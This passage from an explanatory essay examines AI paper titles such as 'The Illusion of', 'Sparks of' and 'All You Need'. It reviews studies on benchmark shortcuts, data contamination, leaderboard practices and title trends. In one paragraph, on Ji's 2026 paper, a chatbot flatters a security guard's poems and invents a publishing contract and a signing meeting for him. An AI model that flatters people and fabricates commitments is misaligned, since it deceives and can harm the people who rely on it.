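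Benchmarks can also make the models themselves look more capable than they are. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (September 2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft tested six models on medical benchmarks that combine text with images such as X-rays, in some cases removing the image. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5's score fell only from 81% to 68% without images. The team then picked 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 38% of them right without it, well above the 20% expected from guessing. When the team replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score without the image dropped to 20%, which suggests that it had been using familiar combinations of questions and options.

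Other results are less damning than the paper's summary of them. Gu and colleagues stress that models change their answers when the options are shuffled. For GPT-5, shuffling lowered accuracy from 38% to 32% without the image but raised it from 66% to 71% with the image. They also swapped the image for one that made a different option correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. That is a large drop, but the model still chose the option that matched the new image about half the time, and the team concedes that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

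Gu and colleagues also acknowledge "real capability gains" between generations of models, even on their harder tests. Their title is fair if the illusion is the belief that a high score proves a model is ready for medical use. The experiments do not show how the models would perform in a clinic.

In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed the reasoning trace instead of the image. They were looking for data contamination, including the hard-to-spot kind where someone rewords the test questions before training a model on them. They made models answer at once, with no intermediate steps. A model that has memorised the link between a question and its answer should still do fairly well, but so should one that can do the calculation without writing it down. To distinguish the two, the team also made versions of the questions with different numbers. One question asks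 for the average number of pages per book in a stack of six books that is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch. The answer is 160. The new version has five notebooks, 15 inches and 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270 and a memorised 160 would be wrong.

The team tried this on Qwen2.5-Math with questions that its developers had confirmed were in the training data. When forced to answer at once, the model got 49% of the original questions right, 43% of reworded ones and 31% of those with new numbers. On questions published after its training, it scored almost the same on the original and altered versions. The method also flagged GPT-4o, which scored 38% on MATH-500 and 33% on the altered questions. It did not flag the newer GPT-5.1, but Lan and colleagues draw no conclusions about that model's training data. The method checks for contamination more directly than Apple's comparison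 of scores on mathematics tests.

The title makes a different claim. When Lan and colleagues let Qwen2.5-Math write out its reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it got 95.8% of the originals right and 96.2% of the versions with new numbers. They conclude that reasoning hides memorisation. But the model did not need memorised answers to solve these problems, because it did just as well on the new versions, where those answers were useless. The questions are easy, and harder ones might give a different result. On this evidence, though, the model had memorised some answers and could also work them out, so its reasoning was not an illusion.

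Lan and colleagues do not cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, but they do cite GSM-Symbolic, an earlier study by members of the same Apple group that also changed the numbers in mathematics problems. They may well have known *The Illusion of Thinking*, since researchers do not usually cite the source of a title. A citation would show only that they knew the paper, not that they took their title from it.

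### A use that is not about capability

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues, as a matter of ethics, that AI advice on careers and other large decisions can leave people with the appearance of a choice while weakening their ability to make one. The term "opting" comes from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it in 2006 for choices that transform a person's life and cannot easily be undone. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot praised the poems of a security guard in Guangdong and invented a publishing contract for him and a meeting to sign it. The paper reports no experiment and does not cite Apple.

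## Did Apple start the pattern, and how does it compare with "Sparks of" and "All You Need"?

Apple did not coin the phrase "the illusion of". *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) applied it to machine learning 19 years before Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*. In the 14 months before Apple's paper, at least three other teams put "illusion" in the title of a paper about language models.

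### Earlier uses of "illusion"

David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, wrote about programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes, such as benign and malignant tumours. He picked ten data sets at random and compared linear discriminant analysis, perhaps the oldest formal method for the job, with the best result he could find in the literature. The old method achieved 85% to 100% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. Hand argued that the extra gains from newer methods were small enough to disappear in real use, for example when a population changes after researchers collect their data.

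Whether those gains are small depends on the measure. On one data set the old method was wrong 8.3% of the time and the best method 1.4%, and by Hand's measure the old method got 91% of the way to the best. But if a program had to make a series of such judgements without an error, it would have an even chance of getting through about 8 with the old method and about 49 with the best, by the formula that Sinha and colleagues used for long tasks. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, replied to Hand that a method can be overhyped and still be important progress. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, agreed that the advances were substantial and questioned only whether they were as great as people claimed. Neural networks, which he had listed among the newer methods, transformed image and speech recognition in the following decade.

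*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), by Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, examines a possible replacement for the transformer, the design behind most language models. A state-space model keeps a running summary, called a state, and updates it with each token, so it should be good at following a changing situation. The paper proves that such models can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input. On a standard assumption in complexity theory, this class excludes following a long series of swaps among five objects. The same limit applies to tracking chess moves in some notations, or the characters in a long story.

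The closest precedent for Apple's title is *An Illusion of Progress?*, from April 2025. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested web agents, which use a language model to operate websites for a person. Developers had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on just 15 websites. Xue and colleagues wrote a crude program that searches Google and opens one of the results, and it solved 51% of a sample of those tasks. They then built a harder test, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had at least two people judge every attempt.

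| Agent | Year | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 2024 | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 2024 | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 2024 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 2024 | 28.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 2025 | 56.3% |
| OpenAI Operator | 2025 | 61.3% |

SeeAct is a simple agent from early 2024, yet three of the other five completed between two and eight fewer tasks than it did out of 300, which is effectively a tie. Of the two agents from 2025, Operator completed twice as many tasks as SeeAct, and Claude Computer Use 3.7 about 1.8 times as many. These agents therefore showed no visible progress during 2024 and a great deal in early 2025, so the question mark in the title is justified. The drop from 90% also has several causes. The new tasks are harder, WebVoyager's automatic judge often passed failed attempts, and the team told the agents not to use Google.

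Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticised Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Singh and colleagues found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Picking the highest of many scores exaggerates a model's quality. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

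Google and OpenAI also each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. In an experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, though the test used the same kind of prompts. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they disclose this.

These dates show that Apple didn't start the pattern, but it may still have made the phrase popular. The parody replies plainly copied its title. Apple's influence on other titles is harder to trace. For example, Dadwal's *The Illusion of State*, a later paper on memory in state-space models, probably echoes Merrill and colleagues' title instead. Counting "Illusion of" titles month by month before and after June 2025 would help test whether Apple popularized the phrase, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

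### Counting "All You Need"

A count does exist for another title formula, meaning a title pattern that other authors reuse with different words filled in. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017), by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, introduced the transformer. Alyakin (2025), in *"All You Need" is Not All You Need for a Paper Title*, searched arXiv on 2 December 2025 for titles containing "all you need" and found 717, 200 of them from that year. In 499 of the titles, something is or is not all you need. Attention is still the most common choice, with 28 titles.

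"Attention Is All You Need" was not the first paper to use "all you need" either. A 2009 physics paper is titled "All you need is N", and two papers on setting up neural networks used the phrase before the transformer paper did. So a formula can be in use for years before a famous paper makes it popular, and the same may be true of "The Illusion of".

Alyakin reports exponential growth because an exponential curve fits the running total almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a running total can only rise and each figure includes all the earlier ones. The count also doesn't adjust for the growth of arXiv itself. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) reports that arXiv received about 244,000 papers in 2024 and puts the doubling time of machine-learning research at two to three years. At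 that rate, the field grew between 5 and 11 times from 2018 to 2025, while "All You Need" titles grew 40 times, from 5 to 200. The formula's share of titles therefore did rise, but only about four to eight times, and this estimate is rough because five titles are a small base.

Alyakin attributes such titles to competition for attention. Researchers need visibility to win funding, slogans spread easily on social media, and preprints have no editor to tone them down. Alyakin gives the example of his own preprint, whose title raised the idea of putting the diabetes drug metformin in drinking water. A medical journal published it under a title about "residual confounding". The explanation is plausible, but Alyakin doesn't test it, for instance by checking whether such titles get more citations. Other fields use stock phrases too. Times Higher Education reports that Mike Thelwall, who studies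 academic publishing, found "standing on the shoulders of giants" in 364 titles.

### "Sparks of" and "Embers of"

Microsoft researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck posted "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" in March 2023. They had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which they described as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence. Schreiner, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, quotes their claim that it could solve new and difficult tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields, with performance "strikingly close to human-level". They conceded that it hallucinated, made mistakes in mathematics and could not do everything a person can.

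Some of the best-known evidence in the 155-page "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" consists of single examples. According to ETCentric's *Microsoft Study*, the researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack an awkward set of objects, including nine eggs and a laptop, so that nothing would fall, and they took its answer as a hint of general intelligence. They also had it write a Socratic dialogue on the dangers of language models, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. Such examples show that the model can do something once, but not how often it fails or whether its training data contained something similar.

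Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University noted that the Microsoft team called its approach "subjective and informal". In a New York Times article reprinted in The San Juan Daily Star, he accused large companies of "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". Marcus objected that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about GPT-4's training data, so no outsider could check whether the model was solving new problems or repeating answers from that data. His objection is more serious because more careful scoring would not answer it.

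Marcus's objection also applies to the Apple paper he praised two years later, since Apple's team could not see Claude's training data either. But contamination inflates scores, so it weakens a claim of success far more than a report of failure. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists an argument by the AI researcher François Chollet among the responses to "Sparks". Chollet argued that benchmarks measure skill, not intelligence, and that a developer can raise skill with enough training data. His argument is relevant to "Sparks", but he made it in 2019, so it was not a reply.

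McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did reply, in *Embers of Autoregression*. Autoregression here means predicting each next word from the words before it, which developers train a language model to do first. They predicted that this training would make a model do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was not. On a simple cipher, the figures were 51% and 13%.

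The type of cipher mattered as well. Shifting every letter by 13 places is over 100 times as common online as shifting by 12. GPT-4 perfectly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

"Embers of Autoregression" allows that language models "might show sparks of artificial general intelligence", though its title sounds like a rebuttal. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected failures, so their figures don't show how often GPT-4 failed in ordinary use, and the models they tested are long out of date. Their advantage over the Microsoft team is that they worked out beforehand where the models would fail and why.

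### What each formula claims

| Formula | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "Sparks of X" | A system shows a first sign of X | Almost nothing, since a spark can be faint and rare |
| "X Is All You Need" | X alone is enough | A case where X alone fails |
| "The Illusion of X" | A system seems to have X but does not | Evidence that it has X, which requires a definition of X |

"All You Need" is the easiest of the three to test. Vaswani and colleagues removed the main components of earlier translation models, kept attention, and got a better translator. The title was still literally false, because a transformer contains other layers too. Rieck, in *There Are Probably No Silver Bullets*, sees such titles as a sign that machine-learning researchers believe too readily in methods that suddenly solve everything. Some surely do, but many of the 717 titles are jokes or homages, which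 are poor evidence of what researchers believe.

An author who titles a paper "The Illusion of X" has more to show, both that something looks like X and that it isn't. Merrill and colleagues could do this because state tracking has a mathematical definition, which let them prove that a kind of model falls short of it. Apple's team had no such definition of thinking. The choice of X therefore matters more than the formula. Bubeck's team and Apple's reached nearly opposite conclusions, but their titles share a weakness, because researchers do not agree on what general intelligence or thinking is.

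### Memory aids or slogans

Bubeck and his colleague Peter Lee settled on "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination, according to The San Juan Daily Star. It did, and one result was McCoy and colleagues' more rigorous study. An outsider can also tell roughly what "The Illusion of Thinking" is about, while less catchy titles are not always as clear. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that acronyms in paper titles at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 0.33 per 100 words in 1987 to 3.21 in 2024.

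Debunking titles may also correct an imbalance. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024) reviewed 2,054 papers. Among those that claimed a record result, 27% said that models can reason and 6% said that they cannot. The sceptical papers included statistical tests more often (39% against 24%). Papers that announce records probably lean towards optimism, so the imbalance in the whole literature may be smaller.

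*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how the slogan "stochastic parrots" came to be misused. The phrase began as shorthand for a broad critique of the size of language models, the origins of their training data and the harms of synthetic text. People then detached it from that critique and used it as a complete theory of what language models are. Lin calls the result a folk theory and notes that researchers hold such theories too. Readers similarly took Apple's title as a finding about reasoning models in general.

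As an example of practical damage, Lin cites the Association for Psychological Science, which warns authors that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin thinks this confuses how developers train a model with what a finished product can do once it has search and checking tools. That may be right, but Lin does not show that the policy's writers got the idea from a slogan rather than from seeing too many invented references.

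The trend towards bolder language also extends beyond titles. Rangarajan and Krishnan counted sensational words, such as claims of novelty or importance, in NeurIPS abstracts and found that they rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per 100 words between 2015 and 2024. The rise was slower outside machine learning. They propose seven writing standards for the conference, including a limit on new acronyms and a plain-language summary, but none concerns catchy titles.

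None of this research measures how a title affects readers. That would take an experiment in which people read the same abstract under different titles and then describe what the researchers found. For now, the argument that titles do harm rests on a few telling episodes, such as the reception of Apple's paper. A careful subtitle offers little protection. Apple's subtitle accurately describes the paper as covering the "strengths and limitations" of reasoning models, but hardly anyone quotes it.
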